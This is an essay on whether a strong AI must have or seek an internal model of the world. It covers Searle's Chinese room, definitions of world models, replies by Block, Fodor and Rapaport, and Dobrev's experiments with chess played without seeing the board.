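# Must a strong AI seek an internal model of the world? Criteria for telling weak from strong systems

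## Searle's distinction and what an internal model is

The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" and "weak AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) as names for two claims about computers and minds, so that he could argue against strong AI without disputing weak AI. People have since used the terms to classify machines, calling a chess program weak AI and a system with something like human breadth strong AI. Some writers hold that a strong system must also have, use or look for an internal model of the world, roughly something inside the system that represents the state of its surroundings and how that state changes. Judging this condition requires first defining "strong", "model" and "must", because writers have meant several things by each.

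### Two claims about programs

Weak AI, in Searle's sense, is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state their hypotheses exactly and test them. A simulation of a rainstorm helps a meteorologist in much the same way, without producing any rain. Searle did not object to weak AI. Strong AI is the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other cognitive states, and that the program therefore explains how human beings understand them too. Searle rejected both parts of this claim, though one could accept the first and still doubt the second, since a machine might understand things in a different way from people.

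Searle denies only that running a program, whichever program it is, could be enough by itself for thinking. He accepts that machines can think, since human beings are machines that do. He sees no obstacle in principle to a man-made machine that thinks, provided that it duplicates whatever causes thinking in the brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. He even allows that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a brain can also be described as running a program. In his Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for handling Chinese characters and so produces the answers of a native speaker.

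Strong AI is thus a thesis about what a program can be, and Searle remarks that "programs are not machines". Course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library quote a later article in which he likewise says that the question concerns the abstract properties of programs, which any substance able to carry the program could implement. An engineer can therefore predict that someone will one day build a thinking artefact without contradicting him. Searle considered a similar objection, that AI researchers will eventually build devices with whatever causal powers thinking requires. He replied that this trivialises strong AI, because it turns a definite thesis, that mental processes are computations over formal symbols, into a label for anything that produces thinking.

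### How the words came to sort machines

The meaning of "strong AI" has changed since Searle. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) calls an artificial intelligence weak if it is narrower than human intelligence, for instance because it handles only fixed tasks, and strong if it is closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality. His examples of weak AI are chess computers and route planners. He writes that strong AI is "increasingly becoming a reality" in chatbots that converse and compose texts on many subjects. He uses a separate term, artificial general intelligence, for systems that equal or surpass people across many tasks. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, by contrast, reserve "strong AI" for a system that can do everything a human can do. Under that definition, a chatbot that List counts as a step towards strong AI would not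 qualify if there were even one human task it couldn't do.

If "strong" refers to breadth of ability, tests of ability can settle whether a system is strong. They cannot settle Searle's question, because he grants that the program's answers are flawless and still denies that it supplies understanding. Neither sense implies the other. A system might match people at every task even if Searle is right that programs do not supply understanding. Someone who believes in strong AI in Searle's sense might also credit a modest program with real but very limited understanding, and List would still class that program as weak.

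Someone who argues that a system is strong because it has a model of the world may be making a claim about the range of things it can do, or claiming that it has a mind. Experiments can provide evidence about the range. They might show, for instance, that systems with models cope better in new situations. To conclude that the system has a mind, one must also assume that the right kind of model suffices for understanding. If the model is just part of the program, Searle denies this assumption.

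### States, actions and a lock

"Model" is hardly a settled word either. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) complained that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition, and *WorldFoundry* (2026) still lists the absence of a shared one among the obstacles to research. There is nonetheless a common core. An internal model consists of a set of states, a record of which state is the present one, and a function that takes a state and an action and gives the next state and an observation:

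(state, action) → (next state, observation)

Where chance plays a part, the function gives probabilities instead of a single result. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) starts from the standard mathematical setting, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this process, the environment is in a state *s* that the agent generally cannot see. When the agent chooses an action *a*, the state changes to *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. The agent's internal model is its own representation of this process.

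A very small world shows what such a thing is good for. A lock is either open or shut, and it flips from one to the other each time somebody presses a button. It makes no sound, and the door looks the same either way. A green light tells a system to press. When the light turns red, the system may press once more or leave the button alone, and then it has one push at the door. The lock starts shut, and the number of green lights is random, anything from one to ten with equal chance. The whole model fits in four rows:

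| State of the lock | Action | Next state | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut | press | open | no change |
| open | press | shut | no change |
| shut | push the door | shut | the door stays put |
| open | push the door | open | the door swings |

Suppose a system's choice depends only on what it observes at that moment. At the red light it observes the same thing in every trial, so it can only press again with some fixed probability *q*. Five of the ten possible numbers are odd and leave the lock open; five are even and leave it shut. The system gets through if the lock is open and it doesn't press the button, or if the lock is shut and it does. Its chance of success is therefore ½(1 − *q*) + ½*q*, which is ½ for any *q*.

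Now suppose a system has one binary digit, which starts at "shut" and flips with every press. At the red light, the system presses once more if the digit is "shut" and otherwise goes straight to the door. The digit records the present state, so the system gets through every time. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes the state in general as something a model must distil from a long history of observations. In this case, a single digit summarises up to ten presses.

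Success at the door doesn't prove that a system has a model, however. A system could count the presses and look up the count in a list of ten entries: after one press, leave the button alone; after two, press again; and so on. It would also never fail within those ten presses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a similar case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves so far. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. One could call the count and the list together a clumsy model with far more states than it needs, but at the eleventh press the list has no entry, while the digit is still right. Li and colleagues want criteria that concern the inside of a system because people who argue about world models often care less about the score on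 a given test than about whether the performance would carry over to new cases.

Definitions also differ on how much of the four-row table a model has to cover. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes models that predict the next observation directly from the history and the current action, with no explicit hidden state. "After an odd number of presses, a push swings the door" is one such prediction, and it supports the same choices as the digit. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, dependence on actions helps separate a world model from a mere predictor, because a model without it cannot answer questions such as what would have happened after a left turn instead of a right. Li and colleagues deliberately set actions aside and ask only whether a network represents the present state, so the digit alone would meet their standard. That standard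 is weaker than requiring the full table, and meeting it does not show that a network can work out the consequences of its possible actions.

### Containing, using and seeking

A system contains a model if an outsider can extract the model from its internal activity. Li and colleagues define this precisely for neural networks. They split the computation into two stages, from input to internal activity and from internal activity to output. The network contains a model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can turn the internal activity into the relevant facts about the world. The function has to be simple because a sufficiently complex one could work out the facts itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can extract the same facts from the raw input. Otherwise the network has not learned the model,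 because the input already contained it.

A system may contain a model without using it. For example, a system could flip its digit at every press but then toss a coin at the red light. An engineer could tell from the digit whether the lock was open, yet the system would get through only half the time. To find out whether behaviour depends on a model, one has to change the model and watch the behaviour. If the engineer flips the digit by hand just before the red light, a system that relies on it fails in every trial, while the one that tosses a coin still gets through half the time.

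Li and colleagues illustrate the same test with a real network, which Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network generated negative continuations when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. Its predictions therefore depended on its model of the reviewer's mood, but only partly, because mood alone does not determine the next character.

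Seeking a model is different from having one. Suppose that after a repair, the lock flips only at every second press, counted from the start of each trial. The system with the digit behaves as before, so it now gets through only when the number of green lights is two, three, six, seven or ten. Its success rate returns to one half, and nothing in its construction will improve it. A system that seeks a model would treat the failures as evidence, try presses and pushes to see what happens, and end up with four states instead of two, because it must now also track whether the number of presses so far is odd or even. The computer scientist Dimiter Dobrev treats this kind of search as the mark of strong AI. The criteria of Li and colleagues do not address it because they apply to an already trained network.

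All three conditions appear, under other names, in a definition eleven years older than Searle's paper. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) call an entity intelligent if it has an "adequate model of the world", can use that model to answer many kinds of question, can get more information from its surroundings when the model is not enough, and can do what its goals require within the limits of its physical abilities. Their sample questions include what will happen next, what will happen if the entity takes a certain action, and whether it can work something out itself or must ask someone else.

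The word "adequate" adds a requirement to this definition. McCarthy and Hayes call a representation epistemologically adequate only if a person or machine can in practice use it to express the facts they actually have. A description of the world as particles and forces may be true and still be useless for recording that John is at home. They also describe the world as a system of automata, in which each part's state and incoming signals determine its next state, as in the table for the lock. This description falls short of their own standard for most purposes, since nobody knows another person well enough to list that person's internal states. A machine that met their definition would need something richer than a list of states and transitions.

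### Three readings of "must"

McCarthy and Hayes define intelligence as requiring a model of the world, so on that reading of "must", a system without a model is not intelligent by definition. No experiment could refute this definition, and one can only ask whether it classifies cases sensibly. They knew that intelligence could instead be defined by the problems an entity solves, and they conceded that some entities might meet a behavioural standard without being organised around a model.

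A claim of mathematical necessity is different because it follows from stated assumptions, so a reader can check both the assumptions and the conclusion. In the lock example, no rule that uses only the present observation does better than one half. This proves that a successful system's choice must depend on the past, but not that the system must keep the two-state digit, since the list of ten entries also meets the requirement. The same checks apply to larger theorems, such as a well-known 1970 result that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby took to show that the simplest good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Li and colleagues object that the result's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

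Engineers who say "must" often mean only that a model is the most practical way to build an intelligent machine. McCarthy and Hayes make this claim too, alongside their definition, when they call machines built to manipulate facts the "best bet". They thought evolving programs by simulated natural selection might also work but would be dangerous, because a program that was intelligent in a way its designer did not understand could get out of control. Such practical claims have to be judged by results, and the results are mixed. Deep reinforcement learning, the training of large neural networks by reward, began with model-free learners, which improve their behaviour without being built to predict how the world will change. Yet Li and colleagues cite evidence that some of these learners develop internal maps of the places they move through, even though their designers did not build in a model.

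Arguments for models often shift between these readings without saying so. Even if including a model is the most promising way to build an intelligent system, it does not follow that a system without one is unintelligent. Nor does a theorem about hidden states establish how the word "strong" should be used.

### Too lax or too demanding

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes minds to things that have none, and chauvinist if it withholds them from things that have them. A criterion for strong AI can go wrong in the same two ways. It is too lax if a plainly weak system meets it, and too demanding if a plainly intelligent system, person or animal fails it. One clear case of either kind counts against the criterion. Searle argues in this way about thermostats. He says the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs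 and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies thermostats have beliefs is false.

Block's example of a machine that sells a Coke for a dime closely resembles the lock. The machine has two states. In the initial state, a nickel produces nothing but moves the machine to the second state, where another nickel produces a Coke and a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change. The machine therefore records whether a nickel has already gone in, which its current input does not show, and its behaviour depends on that record. Nobody thinks the machine wants anything, as Block says, and nobody would call it a strong system in List's sense. A criterion that requires only an internal record of a hidden state, and behaviour that depends on it, is therefore too lax. The formulas in the current literature have the same problem. According to *OpenWorldLib* (2026), researchers typically define a world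 model by probabilities for the next state, the observation and the reward, but many tasks satisfy these formulas without serving the purpose of a world model.

A stricter requirement could exclude too much. If a model had to be a perfect simulator, no human being would have one, and *World Models* says explicitly that a world model need not be perfect. Block argues that functionalism, the theory that mental states are whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other mental states, cannot avoid liberalism (attributing minds to things that lack them) without falling into chauvinism (denying minds to things that have them). It is less clear whether criteria of strength have the same problem, because "strong" in the later sense requires only breadth of ability, which one can measure without first deciding what has a mind. Still, requiring that the system seek a model excludes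 the Coke machine but, read strictly, also excludes a woman who crosses her own kitchen in the dark using a mental map she has had no reason to revise for years. The requirement has to be that she could revise the map if someone moved the table, and an observer who only watches her cross the kitchen cannot tell whether she could.

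## The Chinese room with a model of the world inside it

Moving the table would show whether the woman in the kitchen can revise her map. Searle designed the Chinese room to pass every outward test, so no such test would convince him that a computer understands. That makes the room a hard case for any criterion based on internal models. If adding a model of the world to the program gave the room understanding, Searle would be wrong that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Otherwise, a system could have an excellent model of the world without understanding anything.

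### The room and the argument

Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a badly burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored a "script", a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

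Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. Locked in a room, he receives a batch of Chinese characters, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what characters to hand back. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the English rules the program and the characters he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

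The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument. He argued that programs are purely syntactic, since they operate on symbols by shape alone, while minds have semantic content, since their states are about something. Syntax by itself does not suffice for semantics, so no program by itself suffices for a mind. He uses the Chinese room to support the claim about syntax. Searle accepts that understanding has degrees (he understands French better than German), but he holds that the computer understands nothing.

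### A harbour in the ledger

The original room already held a kind of model, since Schank's script supports predictions about what a diner will do. But the script described restaurants in general and never changed. Suppose instead that the room serves a harbour, and slips of paper keep arriving with reports in Chinese about ships and weather. For each slip, the rule book tells the man which characters to cross out and which to copy into a ledger that has a page for every berth and every ship. Other rules let him work out tomorrow's entries from today's. When somebody asks in Chinese where a tanker could dock if a storm delays the ferry, he applies the rules to the ledger and hands out the right answer without knowing that there is a harbour.

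A port officer who reads Chinese could learn from the ledger which berths are full, so the room contains a model. If she changes an entry, the room's next answer may send the tanker to the wrong berth, so the room also uses the model. If the rulebook included rules for comparing yesterday's forecasts with today's slips and correcting the tables when they do not match, the room would also seek a better model. The man would have more entries to change, but he still would not know which character means "ship" and which means "fog".

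Searle would almost certainly say that adding a world model to the room changes nothing important, because he answered a very similar proposal. Critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and still only matches symbols by their shapes. A map in Chinese characters would likewise be just more characters to him, as would any updates to it from a camera.

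Searle agreed that anyone who met a robot that behaved just like a person would reasonably credit it with a mind. He thought they would withdraw the credit on learning that a man shuffling meaningless symbols accounted for everything it did. The port officer might likewise stop speaking of what the room "knows" once she had seen the man at his desk, but it is not obvious that she should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who applies the same reasoning to human beings. He argues that a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves, so seeing the mechanism would count against brains too. Searle answers that brains have the causal powers that produce understanding, but he does not say what those powers are.

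### Whether the man's ignorance matters

Many critics agree that the man understands nothing but deny that this settles the matter. According to the systems reply, he is only the central processor of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and, in the harbour case, the ledger, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. To the objection that he would now contain two subsystems, Searle replied that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He added that if a program between inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand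 things too, since digestion can be described as information processing.

The remark about squiggles suits Schank's program better than it suits the harbour room, where the reply to a question about berth four depends, through the ledger, on which ship is lying there. Searle could call that a longer chain of squiggles. But it is harder for him to maintain that the Chinese side has nothing even remotely like what the English side has, since English speakers also answer such questions from some record of where things are.

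Memorising the rules does not clearly make the man identical with the system, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve tensor equations when people catch cricket balls. Most of them could not solve such an equation themselves, so a process inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. Block and the philosopher David Cole think that a man who memorised the program would resemble a case of multiple personality, with a Chinese speaker and an English speaker in one head.

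Cole develops this into the virtual-mind reply, which holds that the running program may create a new agent, distinct from the man and the apparatus, much as a games console creates a character with abilities of its own. Cole imagines asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, because his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. If the program also handled Korean, the Korean answers might express quite different memories and deny knowing any Chinese. A single mind could not have both sets of traits, so Cole concludes that any minds here must be distinct from the machinery that runs them. The ledger also illustrates this separation, since the man could believe he was in a desert and every answer about the ships would still be right.

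The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that the system could understand Chinese without affecting the consciousness of the person who does the work, and many readers will agree. But Searle promised to show more than implausibility. His second premise shows at most that Searle himself, one candidate for understanding Chinese, does not understand it. To exclude the other candidates, he needs the general claim that syntax never suffices for semantics, but the room was his evidence for that claim. Searle says that the systems reply begs the question by insisting that the system must understand Chinese. Some of his critics do insist on this, but their objection requires only that the system might understand it.

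*Weak Strong AI* makes a more modest case, building on a remark by the philosopher Margaret Boden. There is clearly some understanding in the room, namely whatever it takes to recognise the symbols and read the rule book, and perhaps a computer can also have some understanding by running a program. This does little to show that the room understands the harbour, because knowing how to obey "cross out this character" is very different from knowing that a ship has sailed.

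### A model for whom?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepted that a computer manipulates symbols and disputed only whether they mean anything to it. He later came to think that he had granted too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he denied that physics alone makes anything a symbol. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so only some materials will work. A computer, by the usual definition, needs only states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concluded that, by this definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

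Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, for instance by requiring that a program's states cause one another. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because he argued that a physical state counts as a computational state only relative to someone who gives it that role. Similarly, explorers might find a chair-shaped object in nature, but it would function as a chair only for people who used it as one.

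The same argument appears in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). According to Preston, it implies that computation can never be enough to give a state content, because computation depends on observers, while whether a state has a certain content is a fact about that state, independent of any observer. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), a reply to the book, distinguishes this argument from the older one. Searle first claimed that a machine's symbols do not determine what they mean, and later questioned whether the machine has symbols at all.

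On this account the harbour ledger is a model only for somebody who reads it as one. While a man does the work, the program at least is real, since Searle accepts that a person who consciously follows rules is carrying out a program. If a circuit replaces the man, there are only electrical changes until a user interprets them. This matters for the work of Li and colleagues, who look for models in the internal activity of networks. If Searle is right, facts about a network alone could not settle whether it contains a model, because the answer would depend partly on the observer.

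According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including David Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland, reply that a computer differs from a wall in what it would have done in other circumstances. Someone could watch a wall during four presses of the lock's button and label its successive states "shut", "open", "shut", "open", "shut". The labels would match the lock, but only because the observer chose them afterwards. Nobody could use them to work out what state the wall would have reached without the third press, whereas the digit that tracked the lock would have ended at "open". Haugeland adds that a system must be able to write its symbols and read them back reliably, and a pattern that someone picks out on a wall fails this requirement too.

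Searle would say that somebody still has to call the digit a digit. That is true of the word, but what anyone calls the digit does not affect whether the system gets through the door. The reply becomes stronger when a model guides action over a long period. Suppose that the ledger controls the harbour's cranes. An engineer could read it as the record of an enormous board game, but if a crane lowers a container into open water, she will find it more useful to read the ledger as a record of ships and berths, because the board-game reading will not help her find the faulty entry. The encyclopedia has a simpler example, a photograph of Alan Turing, which is still of Turing even if the viewer takes him for somebody else. On this view, what a thing represents depends on how it is connected to the world, so an interpretation is a hypothesis about that connection and can be false.

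This seems a good answer to Searle's claim about models, but a much weaker answer to the Chinese room. The man could accept that the ledger represents a harbour, regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and still understand no Chinese. Searle could also object that a container in the water is a mistake only by the port's standards, because the cranes have no goals of their own. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who explains content by the information that states carry, holds that a state has genuine content only if it also has the right history, through natural selection or learning. By that standard, a ledger that follows a programmer's fixed rules has no genuine content, while a system that built its model by correcting its own errors might. Dretske's account therefore gives a reason to care whether a system seeks its model, regardless of how many tasks the system can perform.

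In 1986 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher of AI, asked which version of strong AI Searle had attacked. One version holds that mental states exist wherever the right pattern of processes occurs, and the other adds that something must produce those processes in the right way. Sloman thought that Searle had attacked the first, while most of Searle's opponents were defending the second. If spilled ink happened to produce every correct entry in the ledger for a day, the pattern would be there, but nothing would have kept the entries correct if a ship had left early. WordStar in the wall is the same kind of case, so it is not a counterexample to a theory that requires a reliable mechanism.

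The Chinese room is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the man follows his rules reliably. Jerry Fodor tried in 1991, arguing that in a real run of a program each symbol must directly cause what comes next, with no person in between, so Searle in his room is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms. Sloman did not rely on it. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), he had already argued that computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand. He thought a dispute over whether they *really* understand was only about definitions, though he added that an ethical question would remain.

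### Meaning from links among symbols

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, rejects the premise that syntax cannot suffice for semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "syntactic semantics" holds that understanding a word means linking it to a concept, which is itself a structure of symbols inside the same system. The encyclopedia illustrates this family of views with the word "kiwi". A system might link it to "bird", "flightless" and stored images of typical kiwis, while "flightless" gets its meaning from a negation attached to the idea of flying under one's own power. These links are all syntax in Searle's sense, but together they form something like a mental dictionary. The harbour room has such links, since its rules connect the character for a ship to an entry that changes when the ship moves.

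The view is attractive because people seem to be in the same position. A harbour pilot has internal states in her head rather than the harbour itself. Some come from her eyes and ears and others from words, and her grasp of the word "berth" must involve some relation between them. Rapaport compares the room with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and learned language from patterns that her teacher spelled into her palm. She felt both the patterns and the water that one of them named as touches on her skin, and she came to understand the word by connecting one set of sensations with the other.

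But internal links probably can't determine what the symbols are about. A railway yard could have as many tracks as the harbour has berths, with trains that happen to come and go exactly as the ships do. The two ledgers would then have the same structure, and the relations among the entries would not show whether they concerned ships or trains. More detail makes such coincidences less likely but doesn't rule them out. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield has complained of a "pernicious indeterminacy" in computational accounts of meaning, and the two ledgers suggest why one might worry about it.

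The natural remedy is to add that the ledger is about ships because ships cause its entries to change. Fodor argued along these lines in 1980. He agreed with Searle that a program alone is not enough for beliefs, but he saw a fallacy in Searle's treatment of the robot. In Fodor's view, Searle had shown at most that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link to the world, which does not imply that every other kind would fail.

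Fodor's criticism seems right, but accepting it means giving up strong AI as Searle defined it. The same program would have beliefs about trains if it were connected to the railway yard, and might have no beliefs at all if it were connected to nothing. Searle had noticed that anyone who thinks the camera makes the difference has conceded that thinking is not solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols. The philosopher Tim Crane, who also wants to connect the room to the outside world, openly concedes this. A defender of strong AI therefore cannot simply appeal to an internal model. A model that is just part of the program may not determine what it is about, and if its connections to the world determine this, the program alone is not enough for thought.

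### Every conversation on a list

Block was among the first to press the systems reply against Searle's argument, but he did not think that fluent conversation was enough for intelligence. In the early 1980s he imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass Turing's test, in which a computer must pass for a human being in written conversation. Block denied that it would be intelligent, because its programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance.

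Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge had only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, ten turns would require 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, stored conversations. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because he wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to converse sensibly.

A list of this kind could give the same answers about the harbour as the ledger throughout the test, but it would be harder to update. If the port officer changes the tanker's berth in the ledger, every later answer that depends on it changes too. The list has no entry for the tanker's berth, so she would have to find and rewrite every stored conversation in which the tanker's position makes a difference.

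Philosophers who reject Searle's conclusion, such as Georges Rey, can therefore still have good reasons to look inside a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rey's version of functionalism does not count every system that passes Turing's test as thinking, because how it passes also matters. He sketches a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions from its goals and its representations of the world, and translates natural language into and out of those representations. An internal model is essential to this sketch, but it would be too lax a criterion on its own, since ordinary port-management software could meet it, much as Block's Coke machine met a simpler criterion.

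### Language models

In 2001, the engineer Robert Damper could still dismiss the Chinese room because a program that conversed like a native speaker was science fiction. That objection has lost its force, but the argument hasn't changed, because it never depended on how the program was written. Running a language model means doing an enormous amount of arithmetic. With enough paper and enough centuries, the man in the room could do it all by hand without learning what any of the numbers represented.

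Paul and Patricia Churchland, and separately Andy Clark, agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's but thought he was wrong about neural networks, which work more like the brain. That distinction alone does not exempt language models from his argument, since the man in the room can calculate a network's output too. The Churchlands' stronger objection is that the system may understand even if the man does not, just as a whole brain understands English although no single neuron does.

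The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses language models in a version of its Chinese room entry published after Searle's death in 2025. The entry's author put Searle's questions to ChatGPT in 2024. ChatGPT replied that it understood English words, and it explained how a hamburger differs from the word "hamburger". When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, ChatGPT said yes and denied having genuine comprehension. The entry treats this contradiction as a sign that such systems are "not there yet", but allows that developers may remove it. Neither answer is good evidence about understanding, because a system trained on large amounts of human writing can reproduce either side of a familiar debate.

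The entry also raises a harder problem for Searle. If machines came to use language as well as people do in every context, and a thought experiment still showed that they did not really understand, then no test could detect real understanding, and having it would make no difference to anything people use language for. Searle answered a related objection, that behaviour is our only evidence for other people's minds, by saying that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This explains why he held his position, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a particular machine understands.

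The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whom the entry also cites, suggested in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions with the equations but without a deep grasp of why the equations are as they are. That is close to crediting a system with understanding because it has a model that works. If researchers found that a language model's answers depend on a detailed model of the world inside it, Rey and Rapaport could both count this in favour of its understanding something. Searle would reply that the man doing the arithmetic had still learned nothing about the world. The discovery could not settle the dispute, because Searle and the other two disagree about whether facts of this kind bear on understanding at all. Researchers may have good reason to ask about models instead, since experiments can answer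 that question, but the result answers Searle's question only for someone who has already rejected his argument.

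## Chess played without seeing the board

Dimiter Dobrev, a mathematician at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, distinguishes strong AI from weak AI by whether it searches for a model of the world. In *Description of the Hidden State of the World* (2024), he writes that an AI that does not try to understand the world is weak, and that the way to strong AI is to describe the world's internal state. By understanding a world, he means knowing its current state, including the part that is out of sight, and how each action will change that state.

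This proposal comes from Dobrev alone, in a paper with English and Bulgarian versions. His publication list, on a project page called *Artificial Intelligence*, shows the paper only on viXra, an archive that does not referee what it posts. Some of the underlying theory appeared in the *Serdica Journal of Computing*, which his institute publishes. The claim is still worth testing because it is specific enough that a test could show it to be false.

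In the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2024) calls weak AI an imitation of AI and says that the idea came from people who thought real AI was impossible. But Searle, who introduced the term, used it for a claim about computers as research tools, and he accepted that machines can think.

### Copying an expert or describing a world

According to Dobrev, most researchers train a program on a record of an expert at work. The record pairs each of the expert's observations with the action the expert then took. The researchers look for the simplest function *f* from observations to actions that agrees with the record, usually a neural network. Dobrev calls the results astonishing, but a program trained this way has no memory. It suits a world in which the present observation shows everything that matters (full observability). Without memory, it would get through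 the door half the time when the lock's light is red.

Where something important is hidden, the program needs a memory that it updates at each step, and so does the world, whose memory is its internal state. Dobrev writes the two side by side:

*f*(memory, observation) → (action, new memory)

*g*(state, action) → (next observation, next state)

The function *g* generalizes the lock's table. A program that understands its world has found approximations to *g* and to the present state, which together serve as its memory. It can then work out what several possible sequences of actions would lead to and choose the best.

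Dobrev approximates *g* rather than *f* mainly because most experience is not worth copying. A beginner's chess games are full of blunders, and a program that imitated them would blunder too, but the same games still show how a bishop moves. A description of the world also leaves the goal open. Someone who knows how chess works can play to win or to lose, whereas a copy of a player who wants to win can only play to win. In *Language for Description of Worlds*, Dobrev (2020) separates the question "What's going on?" from "What should I do?" and complains that most authors rush to answer the second before the first.

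### A player who receives only moves

A chess player can normally see almost everything that matters on the board, but not all of it. For example, a player whose king has moved and come back may no longer castle, even though the board can look the same as before. Dobrev wanted a world in which the player has to imagine nearly everything, so in 2020 he let the player see only one square at a time. The player has six actions: it can shift its gaze in four directions, lift the piece it is looking at, or put the lifted piece down.

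Even this small world is too big for a table like the lock's. Dobrev cites an estimate of about 10⁴⁵ chess positions, and the table must also record where the player is looking, which multiplies the number by 64. Such a table would be too large for any computer to store or for any player to fill in from experience in a lifetime. He concludes that the description must consist of small parts, which he calls event-driven models, that a program can find and correct one by one. For example, the days of the week form a model with seven states, and midnight moves the world from each state to the next.

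In the 2024 paper, the player receives only moves and never sees the board. Each move consists of four coordinates, two for the square a piece leaves and two for the square where it lands. This gives 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, few of which are legal at any given time. The opponent is a program that looks three moves ahead, finds the two best moves and chooses between them by coin toss, because Dobrev thinks the world would be too simple otherwise. The expert to be copied looks ten moves ahead and always plays the best move it finds. A program trained on many of the expert's games would have to work out its next move from the list of moves so far, without being told that there is a board.

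Dobrev's *AI That Thinks in Its Mind* (2025), a preprint without peer review, takes away the expert as well. The player must discover the rules by trying moves. After each attempt, it learns the opponent's reply and one of eight results: a win, a loss, a draw, a correct move or one of four kinds of error. Losing the game costs 10 points, and the errors cost far more:

| What was wrong with the attempted move | Points |
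|---|---|
| no piece of the player's colour in the starting column | −400 |
| a piece in that column, but not on the starting square | −300 |
| a piece on the square, but no legal move to the target column | −200 |
| a legal move to that column, but not to the target square | −100 |

A player with the white pieces can therefore check whether one of them is on a particular square by trying to move from it. Any result better than −300 means a white piece is there. In the easiest version, the player moves for both sides in turn. The answer to "Is one of my pieces in the corner?" then switches between yes and no after every correct move, at least until the rook leaves, which is the first clue that there are two colours. If the player always has white, it never moves a black piece and has to infer that black pieces exist from how they obstruct its own. A white rook must stop on the square before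 another white piece, but it can move one square further to capture a black one.

Chess played without seeing the board illustrates well what seeking a model would involve. The player runs tests only to gain information, and it invents unseen objects to explain the results. Dobrev concedes that nobody learns chess this way, since people start with a teacher and a visible board. He also built the description by hand. He argues that a program could find it piece by piece, but he does not present one that has.

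### What a function of the whole game can do

Dobrev thinks language models cannot lead to general intelligence because they are functions without memory and because they imitate experts instead of learning from their own experience. He acknowledges that a language model takes in the whole conversation, not just the last question, but he thinks this only restores full observability by treating the conversation as one large observation. He also rejects the argument that a language model is not a function because it can answer the same question in different ways. He says the model computes a fixed table of probabilities, and then something like a coin toss picks the answer.

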